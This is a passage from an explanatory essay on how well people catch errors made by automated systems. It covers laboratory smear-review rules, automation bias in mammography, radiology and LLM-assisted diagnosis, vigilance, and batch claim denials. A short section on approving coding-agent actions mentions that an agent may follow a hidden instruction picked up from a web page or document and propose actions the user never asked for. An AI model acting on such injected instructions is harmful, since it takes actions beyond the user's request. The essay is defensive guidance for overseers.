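| Rules called for a review | 1,483 | 2,476 |
| Rules would have released the result | 386 | 8,953 |

The rules missed 21% of the 1,869 samples that had a significant finding. The group gives a lower figure, 2.9%, because it counts the misses as a share of all samples, including those with nothing to find. Many of the misses were probably minor, because the definition of a significant finding included moderately misshapen red cells as well as blasts. The rules also sent 30% of all samples for review, and nearly two-thirds of those slides showed nothing significant.

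The group urges each laboratory to test the rules on its own patients before using them. A hospital laboratory in Johannesburg did so and adjusted several limits. For example, it lowered the limit for a low white-cell count from 4 to 2 billion per litre because low counts are common there, partly due to HIV. In its tests, the adjusted rules missed fewer than 5% of abnormal samples, but few of those samples came from people with malaria. Vaughan, Alli and colleagues later applied the rules to 153 samples known to contain malaria parasites (*Assessment of International Consensus Group for Haematology smear review rules*, 2018). The rules flagged 132 for review, including every severe case, and missed 21.

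The examiners then missed the parasites in 13% of the smears they reviewed. They found them in 93% of smears with more than 0.5% of red cells infected, but in only 37.5% of those with fewer. If rules flag 86% of cases and examiners catch 87% of the flagged ones, the two steps together find about 75% of cases. This combined rate matters for a patient whose doctor has ordered only a routine blood count. The patients in this study did not depend on it, because their doctors had suspected malaria and ordered a specific test.

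### Which reviews changed anything

Brown and colleagues studied the last human step, the pathologist's review. They went through 1,782 smears that technologists had sent to pathologists over about 18 months, and recorded why each was sent and whether the pathologist changed or added to the technologist's interpretation. The table shows the main reasons for review and the totals for all reasons.

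| Reason for the review | Reviews | Interpretation changed | Change likely to affect the patient's care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low platelet count | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| High platelet count | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Low white-cell count | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| High white-cell count | 131 | 2 (2%) | 1 |
| Atypical lymphocytes | 332 | 16 (5%) | 5 |
| Blasts | 443 | 49 (11%) | 30 |
| Large abnormal cells | 59 | 28 (47%) | 12 |
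| "Other", with a written reason | 263 | 84 (32%) | 51 |
| All reviews | 1,782 | 195 (11%) | 105 (6%) |

Reviews triggered only by a number wasted the most effort. An analyser counts platelets better than a person does, and a technologist had already checked the slide for clumps. A pathologist can help identify the type of cell on the slide. In June 2025, the laboratory stopped sending smears to pathologists for low or high platelet counts or low white-cell counts. The share of reviews that changed the interpretation rose from 7% to 16%, and the number of reviews per blood count fell by 17%. The change saved only about $50 a day.

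The most useful trigger for review was the technologist's own doubt. About a third of the "Other" reviews, or roughly 87, took place because the technologist could not classify a cell. Pathologists changed the interpretation in 77% of these, and in 50% the change was likely to affect care. By that count, about 5% of the reviews produced some 40% of the changes likely to affect care. Technologists can spot odd cells that the people who wrote the review rules did not foresee. Letting them request a review at their own discretion adds almost no work, as long as they don't start passing on every slide.

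The study included only smears that had reached a pathologist, so Brown and colleagues could not count abnormal cells that a technologist had missed or misnamed on slides that were never sent on. They also had no comparison group, and judged the likely effect on care largely from the type of change. They kept high white-cell counts and atypical lymphocytes as triggers for review, despite their low yield, because a few of those reviews had found something serious.

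*The Impact of Pathologist Review on Peripheral Blood Smears* (Nakashima, Coulter and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 22 laboratories, reports clinically relevant findings in a median of 53% of the reviews that technologists requested. This need not contradict the results above, because the survey counted any relevant finding by the pathologist, even if the technologist had already seen it. Pathologists agreed with the technologist's reason for the review in 89% of cases, similar to the 89% of Nashville reviews that changed nothing.

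Laboratories can make similar cuts one step earlier, to the analyser flags that send smears to technologists. Olga Pozdnyakova of Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, interviewed in *Optimizing hematology workflows without compromising quality* (Lawrence, 2026), says that manufacturers set analysers to be "very sensitive, but not very specific". Her laboratories replaced the platelet flags with a rule that combines a low platelet count with a large average platelet size, and they now review over 300 fewer smears a day. The rule's sensitivity is only about 80%, however, so whether it is worth using depends on how much harm the missed cases could cause.

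### Release rules learned from data

A newer approach is to train a program on past samples instead of writing the rules by hand. In *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026) did this with 63,201 blood counts from a hospital in southern Thailand. They treated a result as unfit for automatic release if the smear showed immature or atypical cells or clumped platelets, or if the analyser's white-cell breakdown differed too much from a manual count. Of the samples, 31% met at least one of these criteria.

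Their best model, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. They set it to two levels of sensitivity and compared it with the hospital's existing rules on 12,641 samples that it had not trained on. Their percentages work out to roughly these numbers:

| | Unfit results released (of about 3,910) | Sound results held (of about 8,730) |
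|---|---|---|
| Hospital's rules | 430 | 4,760 |
| Model at 95% sensitivity | 190 | 1,620 |
| Model at 97.5% sensitivity | 100 | 2,710 |

At both settings, the model released fewer bad results and held back fewer good ones. It relied most on the analyser's own white-cell flags, so the improvement came largely from combining existing signals better.

These results call for caution because the test covered one hospital and the model had no delta checks, so it could not detect results that were implausible for a particular patient. Its measured sensitivities almost exactly match the two targets, which suggests that the thresholds were fitted to the test samples and that results on new samples might be slightly worse. Overall sensitivity also treats all errors alike. Only 358 of the 63,201 samples contained blasts, or about 70 in a test set of this size, so a model could miss many of them and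 still reach 95% sensitivity overall.

The manual count used as the standard of comparison is itself uncertain. Nearly all the unfit results (18,703 of 19,540) involved a disagreement with the manual count, and the limit for neutrophils was 5%. If 60% of a patient's white cells are neutrophils, a manual count of 100 cells will be more than five percentage points off about a quarter of the time by chance. If the technologists counted 100 cells, some of the "unfit" analyser results may have been correct, and differed from the manual count only because the manual sample was small.

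Release software also needs a trial period in which people review the same results. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes one in a chemistry laboratory, where small changes in voltage or water conductivity were slightly shifting some electrolyte results. The software kept approving these results because each one stayed within its limits. People noticed the problem during manual review, and the laboratory tightened the limits.

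### What the examiner needs

The technologist and the pathologist in Vancouver both have the raw evidence, the slide. The pathologist also has facts that the analyser lacked, such as the patient's diagnosis. A falling platelet count means something different in a patient who started chemotherapy last week than in one who came in with a broken wrist. An examiner who has only the machine's inputs can catch errors in its reasoning, but not errors caused by missing information.

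Plans for manual examination can easily overlook the time it takes. If a slide takes ten minutes, a technologist can examine at most 48 in an eight-hour shift without breaks. A laboratory that assigns one person 80 slides in a shift forces that person to rush some of them, even if its procedure requires a full count.

The examiner also needs the power to stop the decision. In Vancouver, the white-cell breakdown stays on hold until somebody has checked it. At another laboratory, *Criteria for Review of Peripheral Blood and Body Fluid Smears* directs that the pathologist's review should not delay the report unless the identity of a cell is in doubt. This compromise is sensible, but it turns most of those reviews into audits, so the laboratory must be ready to correct a report after a doctor has read it.

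Finally, the examiner should record a reason as well as a verdict. Brown and colleagues could identify the useless triggers only because technologists had written the reason for every referral on a form, and pathologists had written what they changed. Verdicts alone would have shown that pathologists agreed 89% of the time, but not which reviews to drop. The next examiner can also check whether a recorded reason holds for the evidence in front of them.

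### Reading before seeing the machine's answer

The laboratory routine is weaker on the order of reading, because reviewers see an earlier finding before they examine the slide themselves. The technologist already knows that the analyser has flagged possible blasts, and in Nashville the pathologist receives the slide with the technologist's interpretation. Some laboratories use a digital microscope that photographs the white cells and sorts them provisionally, so the technologist starts from the machine's classification and corrects it. The agreement rates above don't show how often the second person would have reached the same reading alone.

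If an examiner writes down a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, agreement between the two is stronger evidence. When two readers who tend to make different mistakes both find blasts independently, the finding is much more likely to be right than if one merely accepted the other's answer. The hospital can also use the written judgement to measure what each reader contributes and whether the examiner was right to change their mind. Recording the judgement first offers some protection against automation bias, because the examiner has to search the whole slide before learning where the machine found something.

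The examiner should see the evidence but not yet a conclusion, such as "blasts, 4%" or a box drawn around a shadow on a scan. Blood-count data and the patient's history are evidence. All 137 pathologists who completed the survey in *Evaluating Pathologist Practices in Peripheral Blood Smear Review* used both when they read a smear, and it would be foolish to take them away.

The main objection to hiding the machine's answer until the examiner has judged the case is that it takes more time, because the examiner then has to look at the answer and reconcile the two. Hiding the machine's marks may also remove the main benefit of using it, for instance if the marks direct a radiologist to a few of the several hundred images in one scan. And if the machine flagged the case, the examiner knows that it found something, even if the screen hides what it was.

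The decision rule for choosing cases can settle when the extra time is worth spending. If reading unaided first raises the catch rate by Δc and adds Δk to the cost of an examination, it pays when

p · Δc · L > Δk

Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of cases, and the better order raises the catch rate by ten percentage points but takes one extra minute per case. Catching one more error then takes an average of 500 extra minutes, so the better order is worthwhile if the loss averted is worth more than that much work. This is easily true of a missed leukaemia, but not of a badly named function in a computer program. The ten points are an assumption, and the real gain has to be measured in experiments on automation bias.

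Pathologists in Nashville review about three smears a day, so writing a one-minute note before unfolding the technologist's form would take them about three minutes a day. In breast screening, one radiologist may read a hundred mammograms in a session, and an extra minute for each would add 100 minutes. A screening service could reserve the unaided reading for cases where a miss would do the most harm, or use it on a random share of cases to find out whether it changes anything.

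### A doctor with a suspicious finding

When an AI program marks a possible nodule on a chest scan, the radiologist should first return to the original images with the mark switched off, check that they belong to the right patient, and look at the possible nodule in more than one plane. The radiologist should examine the rest of the scan just as carefully, because a marked nodule in one lung can distract from an unmarked one in the other.

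Comparing the scan with earlier images, the equivalent of the laboratory's delta check, often settles the question. A solid nodule that has not grown in two years is usually harmless, while one that was absent six months ago needs an explanation. If the program received only the latest scan, the earlier images also provide information it lacked.

Repeating a test makes sense if something about it changes. Rerunning the same program on the same image will usually return the same answer, just as rerunning a tube of blood with clumped platelets usually returns the same count. A new photograph in better light, a scan from another angle or a different kind of test can fail in a different way, so its result adds evidence.

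If doubt remains, the radiologist can ask a colleague, preferably showing them the images before mentioning the program's finding or their own opinion. A second opinion is most useful when the radiologist wants to dismiss the finding, because a later scan or biopsy will probably correct a wrong acceptance, though with some burden on the patient, while after a wrong dismissal nobody may look again for a year. The radiologist should therefore give a specific reason for a dismissal, such as "blood vessel, seen end-on; unchanged since 2023", and not only "benign".

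### A user with a command to approve

Most people who use a coding agent or an office assistant have no training in reading commands. They can still examine an action usefully by asking what it changes, whether anybody can undo it, and whether they asked for it. For example, if a user asks an agent to free some space on a laptop and the agent requests permission to delete a folder named "old exports", the user can check what is in the folder, whether anybody could restore it, and whether the request covered deleting it.

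To find out what the action changes, the user should open the folder in the ordinary file browser and read the names and dates of the files. The agent's statement that the folder contains only duplicates can't serve as the check, because it is part of the output being checked. For other actions, the evidence may be a message's recipients, or the amount and payee of a transfer. Many programs offer a trial run, which lists what a command would change without making the changes.

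An approval prompt may not show the details that determine whether an action can be undone. A file dragged to the recycle bin is easy to recover, but one deleted by a shell command usually isn't unless a backup exists. Before approving the command, the user should confirm that the backup includes the file's folder. Nobody can reliably take back a sent email or a published password.

The last question is the easiest for lay users because they know best what they asked for. If they asked for more space, deleting old exports fits the request, but switching off the virus scanner or sending the folder to an unfamiliar address does not, however plausible the agent's explanation. The agent may have picked up a hidden instruction from a web page or document it read. It helps to decide what the next step should be before reading the prompt, just as it helps an examiner to read first unaided.

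Sometimes the user cannot examine the action at all. A good test is whether they can say in one plain sentence what the action will change. If they can't, the sensible response depends on how much could go wrong.

| What the user can establish | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| What the action changes, that they asked for it, and that they can undo it | Approve |
| What it changes and that they asked for it, but it is permanent | Make a copy first if possible, and check every item before approving |
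| Not what it changes, but it can affect only a copy that they know how to restore | Approve if the work is worth the risk; the copy provides the safety |
| Not what it changes, and it may be permanent or reach other people, money or passwords | Refuse, or pass it to somebody who can read it |
| That they did not ask for it | Refuse, and find out why the agent proposed it |

Refusing usually delays the work by a few minutes, because the agent can propose a smaller step or move the files somewhere safe instead of deleting them. At home there may be nobody to pass the question on to, and then an action that the user can't understand or reverse should not go ahead. An employer that gives its staff such agents should name someone to answer these questions, as the Nashville laboratory does for a technologist with a puzzling cell. An unsure user has to guess if the prompt offers only "yes" and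 "no".

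## Measuring how many machine errors people catch

A hospital that relies on its staff to catch a program's mistakes needs to know how many they catch. Its ordinary records seldom show this, because an error that everyone misses looks like a correct decision until the patient falls ill. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that human oversight of AI assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, which is not always true. Researchers test this assumption by planting errors for reviewers to catch.

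### Planting errors and counting both ways

Researchers start with cases whose true answer is already known, for example from a biopsy or three years of follow-up. They include some cases that the machine gets wrong, using either its real errors or errors they have added to its output. Examiners then judge the cases with and without the machine's output. The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that examiners correct when they can see its output. Their unaided result on the same cases shows how many they could have caught, and the difference between the two is the harm done by seeing the output. The same design would work for a coding agent. Researchers would mix harmful commands in with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users refuse.

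A catch rate alone leaves out the cases in which the machine helps the examiner correct a mistake. Suppose an examiner working alone judges 80 of 100 cases correctly. With the machine's help, they correct 12 of their 20 mistakes but abandon nine of their 80 right answers. Accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, but a study that reported only the rise would omit the nine patients whom the examiner would have diagnosed correctly without help. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of change among medical students. The students gained most from AI where their own diagnoses were weakest, but they did not seem able to tell its helpful influence from the harmful.

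People who read the same scan twice may remember it the second time, which makes their two readings hard to compare. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran three versions of one experiment to deal with this. Some radiologists read each patient's X-ray only once, with different patients under each condition. Others read the same patients under every condition, in four sessions at least two weeks apart. A third group read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The first version avoids the memory problem but can't show how one person changes their mind about a case. The third can show this, but it can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look. The team found no sign that reading order affected accuracy.

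Catch rates are also imprecise when a test includes only a few planted errors. If an examiner catches five of 14, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 13% and 65%. A hospital that wants to test its own staff has to pool results from several examiners or plant many more errors.

### Cancers that the program missed

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same images with Lunit, a commercial program that marks suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100. It displayed every mark that scored 10 or more. The researchers had chosen images on which the program was often wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

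| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: median share that readers found | 71% | 39% |
| Normal images the AI marked: median share that readers cleared | 21% | 39% |
| Pauses of the eye per second, on cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of each pause, on normal images the AI marked | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

Of the 14 cancers that the program missed, a typical reader found about ten when working alone but only five or six when using the program. A human check could therefore catch most of the cancers the program missed, but nearly half of that benefit disappeared once the readers could see the program's output.

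The program's false alarms did no such damage. Readers correctly cleared more of the falsely marked images with the program than without it, although they did badly both times. Working alone, they wrongly recalled 79% of these healthy women, so they mostly made the same errors as the program on these images. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided. After the program put three marks on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, only two readers did, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

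A reader can check a mark by looking at the marked area and comparing it with the other breast. When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, the reader has to search the whole image without its help. Taib and colleagues told Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, that readers searched less and paused less often when the AI had failed to highlight the right area. The eye-tracking data only partly support this. The rate of pauses fell by about 6%, while the share of unmarked cancers that readers found fell by 45%. Some readers probably looked straight at the cancer but dismissed their suspicions because the AI hadn't marked it.

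In the second round the readers missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, which could partly be because they had become less willing to recall anyone. All ten read without AI first, so the study can't fully separate the program's effect from that of a second reading. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar pattern from another set of images with an unusually high share of cancers, in which AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%. However, Taib and colleagues found changes in eye movement only where the program was wrong, and a general reluctance to recall women should also have changed eye movement where it was right.

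Whether such a program finds more cancers than it loses depends on how often it is wrong. Let m be the share of cancers that it misses, g the rise in readers' sensitivity on the cancers it marks, and h the fall in their sensitivity on the cancers it misses. The overall change in sensitivity is then

(1 − m) · g − m · h

In this study h was 32 percentage points. If g were 5 points, readers would find more cancers with the program than without it, provided the program missed fewer than about 14% of them. In the test set it missed 35%, so g would have had to exceed 17 points to make up the loss.

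This may explain why studies of the same kind of software seem to contradict each other. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), which also tracked readers' eyes, reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. In *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, Hall (2026) describes a study that *Radiology* published a week after Taib's, in which general radiologists using AI found cancers at a rate close to that of breast specialists. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, argues that the difference between the two *Radiology* results comes from who was reading beside the algorithm. The mix of errors seems at least as good an explanation, because Taib and colleagues deliberately filled their set with the program's mistakes,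 and a program in ordinary use should make far fewer.

Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to set their thresholds so the program misses as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also advise against adding marks, since reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These recommendations conflict unless the program improves, because a lower threshold produces more marks.

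Some readers also fail to dismiss false marks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain on scans, some of which had false marks. Inexperienced readers rated the affected scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only seven with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience helped less in the forerunner of the mammogram study, a 2023 experiment with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms that used a simulated AI to make suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82% to 46% even among the most experienced readers.

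### Wrong advice in fluent prose

A language model offers a whole diagnosis with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) tested whether trained doctors can resist such advice when it is wrong. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their answers. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They were free to consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and could also use their ordinary reference sources. Half of the doctors received sound recommendations on every case. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

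Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

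These averages include the cases on which both groups received sound advice. If the flawed advice did harm only on the three cases where it appeared, it reduced correct first choices on those cases by about 29 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among doctors who read the bad advice.

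The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't measure a catch rate in the strict sense. Doctors who received sound advice may have done better than they would have alone, and the 14-point gap would then include both the harm of bad advice and the lost benefit of good advice. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object in a reply that any wrong information has this effect. A doctor who receives a wrong laboratory value, or a confident wrong opinion from a senior colleague, will also make more mistakes. They are right that the trial can't isolate a special deference to machines. That would require another group of doctors who received the same errors under a colleague's name.

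*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* comes close to that comparison. It compares second readers' decisions after a first opinion from a person with their decisions after one from an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. These readers were better at resisting the AI's errors than a colleague's, which fits the objection. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because at the chosen threshold the AI raised too many false alarms for the second readers to correct.

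The right remedy depends on whether doctors defer to machines in particular or to wrong information in general, though the distinction hardly matters to a hospital that is only counting the errors that get through. Teaching doctors about the weaknesses of language models will do little if they would have believed the same mistake in a textbook, and 20 hours of such teaching did not prevent the loss in Qazi's trial. Showing doctors the machine's reasons may not help much either. In an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference small enough to be chance.

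Doctors reject a good deal of bad AI advice. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases, AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports.

### Why good predictions did not help

Advice can fail to help even when it is mostly good, and Agarwal and colleagues offer the most detailed account of how this happens. They asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients of Stanford University's health system. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic program trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, which gives a probability for each of several findings. The radiologists also gave a probability for each finding, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The team judged accuracy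 against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

By that standard, the program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. On average, radiologists who saw the program's predictions moved their estimates towards them and took 4% longer, but were no more accurate. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, a modest gain that the program could not have provided because its only input is the X-ray.

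The average of about zero conceals gains and losses. Seeing the AI's prediction helped when the program was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when its probability was somewhere in the middle. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist arrives at a final opinion:

log(final odds) = b · log(AI's evidence) + d · log(radiologist's own odds)

Odds are the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance it is absent. The AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the AI making its prediction if the finding is present divided by the chance of it making the same prediction if the finding is absent. A perfect reasoner would have b = d = 1 and would count only the evidence the AI adds to what they have already seen.

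The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the program's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. The radiologists had seen the program's track record and 50 worked examples, and only 16% called it inaccurate afterwards, so the neglect wasn't open distrust.

Giving the program too little weight would only shrink its benefit. The harm comes from a second mistake, which the team calls signal dependence neglect: radiologists treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding, and that for one patient the radiologist estimates a 40% chance and the program 30%. Compared with the usual 10%, the program's 30% looks like evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. With the estimated weights,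 the radiologist's final estimate is about 50%. But the program's estimate is based on the same X-ray and is lower than the radiologist's, which is, if anything, a reason to go below 40%.

Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by comparing the prediction on its own with what it added to the radiologist's view. The error in the table is the distance between the stated probability and the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

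| The prediction, taken alone | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way, no more strongly than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Points the right way, but too strongly | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Multiplied by their shares and added up, the three changes come to about +0.002, so the gains and losses cancel almost exactly.

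These radiologists gave the machine too little weight, whereas Taib's readers seem to have relied on it too much. The two results are compatible because the studies looked at different cases. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over all the cases in which the program was confident that nothing was there. It was usually right, so moving towards its assessment helped. Taib and colleagues picked out mammograms on which the program had missed a cancer. Readers who tend to accept a confident all-clear will therefore appear to show good judgement in the first kind of study and automation bias in the second.

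If radiologists are bad at combining their own opinion with the program's, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues compared three ways of deciding a case: the program alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the program's prediction. They valued the radiologist's time at $10 a patient and varied the cost of a missed finding. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the best policy when a miss cost less than $100 was to leave almost every case to the program. When a miss cost far more, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they didn't see the prediction. The most accurate version of the policy reduced the harm from errors and saved $4.90 a patient in reading time, compared with having unaided radiologists read every case.

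The policy seldom pairs a radiologist with the program because the program's prediction was most useful when it was confident that a finding was absent, and in those cases the program did better alone than with a radiologist. When the program was uncertain, radiologists did better than it did, but they did worse with its prediction than without it. If radiologists reasoned perfectly, the policy would assign many more assisted readings.

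This is a strong argument for hiding the machine's answer from the examiner when its confidence is low, rather than just showing it later. But the argument rests on one program, on findings considered one at a time, and on accuracy judged against a panel's opinion. Radiologists who received only the cases the program left undecided would also soon learn that these were the difficult ones, and might read them differently. In addition, 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI.

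### When a person adds accuracy

Other experiments also show that the benefit of pairing people with a model depends on which is better at the task. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that pairing improved results when the people were already better than the model, according to epocrates, a clinical reference service. An August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than the two together. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model alone scored higher than the doctors.

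The earlier arithmetic of overrides explains much of this. With p as the machine's chance of error, c as the catch rate and w as the rate of wrong overrides, and with all errors counted alike, an examiner makes the final decisions more accurate only if

p · c > (1 − p) · w

If a machine is wrong in 20% of cases and an examiner catches 39% of its errors, as in Taib's study, the examiner can overturn almost 10% of its correct decisions before the pair becomes less accurate than the machine alone. If the machine is wrong in 2% of cases, the limit falls to 0.8%. Few examiners are likely to stay within that limit. According to epocrates, algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a program's advice, appears in 75% of the studies of such advice and is strongest among experts.

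However, average accuracy over a whole task is a crude guide to where people are useful. CheXpert was more accurate than most radiologists overall, but less accurate than they were on the cases where it was uncertain. A hospital can identify those cases in advance because the program outputs a probability. People also add accuracy when they have information the machine lacks, such as whether a patient with a cloudy lung has had a persistent cough. They can also help when their mistakes differ from the machine's, as the NHS readers' did on the cancers that Lunit missed, provided they form their own view before seeing its output.

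### From the test room to routine work

Two-thirds of the mammograms in Taib's study showed cancer. In a North American screening population, about 0.4% do, the vision researcher Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025), and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. The catch rate in routine screening could therefore be lower than 39%. It could also be higher, since readers may take less care in a test, where a missed cancer harms nobody, and the ten readers had little experience with the program and may not yet have learned where it fails.

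Readers behave differently in tests than in ordinary screening. The radiologists in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* read images that other radiologists had already assessed in ordinary screening. Without AI, they found markedly more of the cancers than the original radiologists had, and raised markedly more false alarms. A study can therefore measure the effect of AI correctly among its own readers and still give the wrong catch rate for the clinic.

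Records from routine work can show how long people spend on a check without showing whether that was long enough. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that a program had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified, and 99 seconds on those where its safety net had raised an alarm. Sixteen seconds may be too short, or it may be sensible for easy images. The researchers couldn't measure reading times in the group without AI, so there is nothing to compare it with.

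Results in the clinic can differ greatly from expectations. American hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of software, computer-aided detection for mammograms, and insurers paid for it. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit, according to Pesapane.

A screening service could measure its catch rate by having radiologists read a random share of ordinary cases without the program's output, but this would take many cases. At a prevalence of 0.4%, 10,000 mammograms contain about 40 cancers. If the program misses one cancer in ten, only four of those 40 can be used to test whether people catch its misses. The service would need about 35,000 readings to collect the 14 such cancers that Taib and colleagues put into a set of 60. Clauser, a breast radiologist who wrote an editorial on their study, recommends that each hospital regularly test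 the program itself on a separate set of local images, because an update to the software or the mammography machine can change the program's performance without the readers noticing.

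## Keeping examiners attentive and skilled

An examiner who catches 80% of a machine's errors this year may catch far fewer in two years, because working beside a reliable machine changes how people work. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this happens to operators who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft.

Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the controls and take over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge pointed out that this skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may handle the controls like a beginner. Taking over also demands more skill than normal operation, because something is usually wrong by then.

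Knowledge fades in the same way. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The first operators of automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack that experience. She also doubted that a person can check a computer that considers more factors and works faster than people can. The operator cannot follow each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

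Her paper is an argument about control rooms, where operators wait for alarms and get far less practice than a radiologist who reads scans all day. But any human check can get worse when errors become rare, or when examiners have too little time or lose the ability to work unaided.

### Errors become rare

Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened. People who search actively also miss more when targets are rare. In 2005 the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as a guard looks for weapons in X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. When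 people seldom find anything, they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting a find.

Wolfe and other researchers later tested radiologists in a working hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists then read all 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in one session and missed 12% of the cancers. Rarity may not fully explain the gap, since people who know they are taking a test may search harder.

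The prevalence effect weakens the check, but it does not make a better machine more dangerous. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and examiners miss 16% of them, leaving 16 errors. An improved machine makes ten errors, and examiners now miss 30% of them, leaving three. Even if examiners caught none, only ten would remain. It would be a mistake to assume that examiners still catch 84%, expect 1.6 errors to remain, and use the machine for riskier work on that basis.

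### Volume leaves too little time

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx picked out claims whose treatment did not match the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the reviews took place after treatment, so they denied nobody care, and that the program was a simple tool for speeding up payment of common, low-cost procedures. That reply concerns how much harm a wrong refusal does, but it does not show that a doctor examined the claims.

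At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. An employer can do this calculation before a check begins, just as a laboratory can work out how many slides fit into a shift.

### Unaided skill may fall

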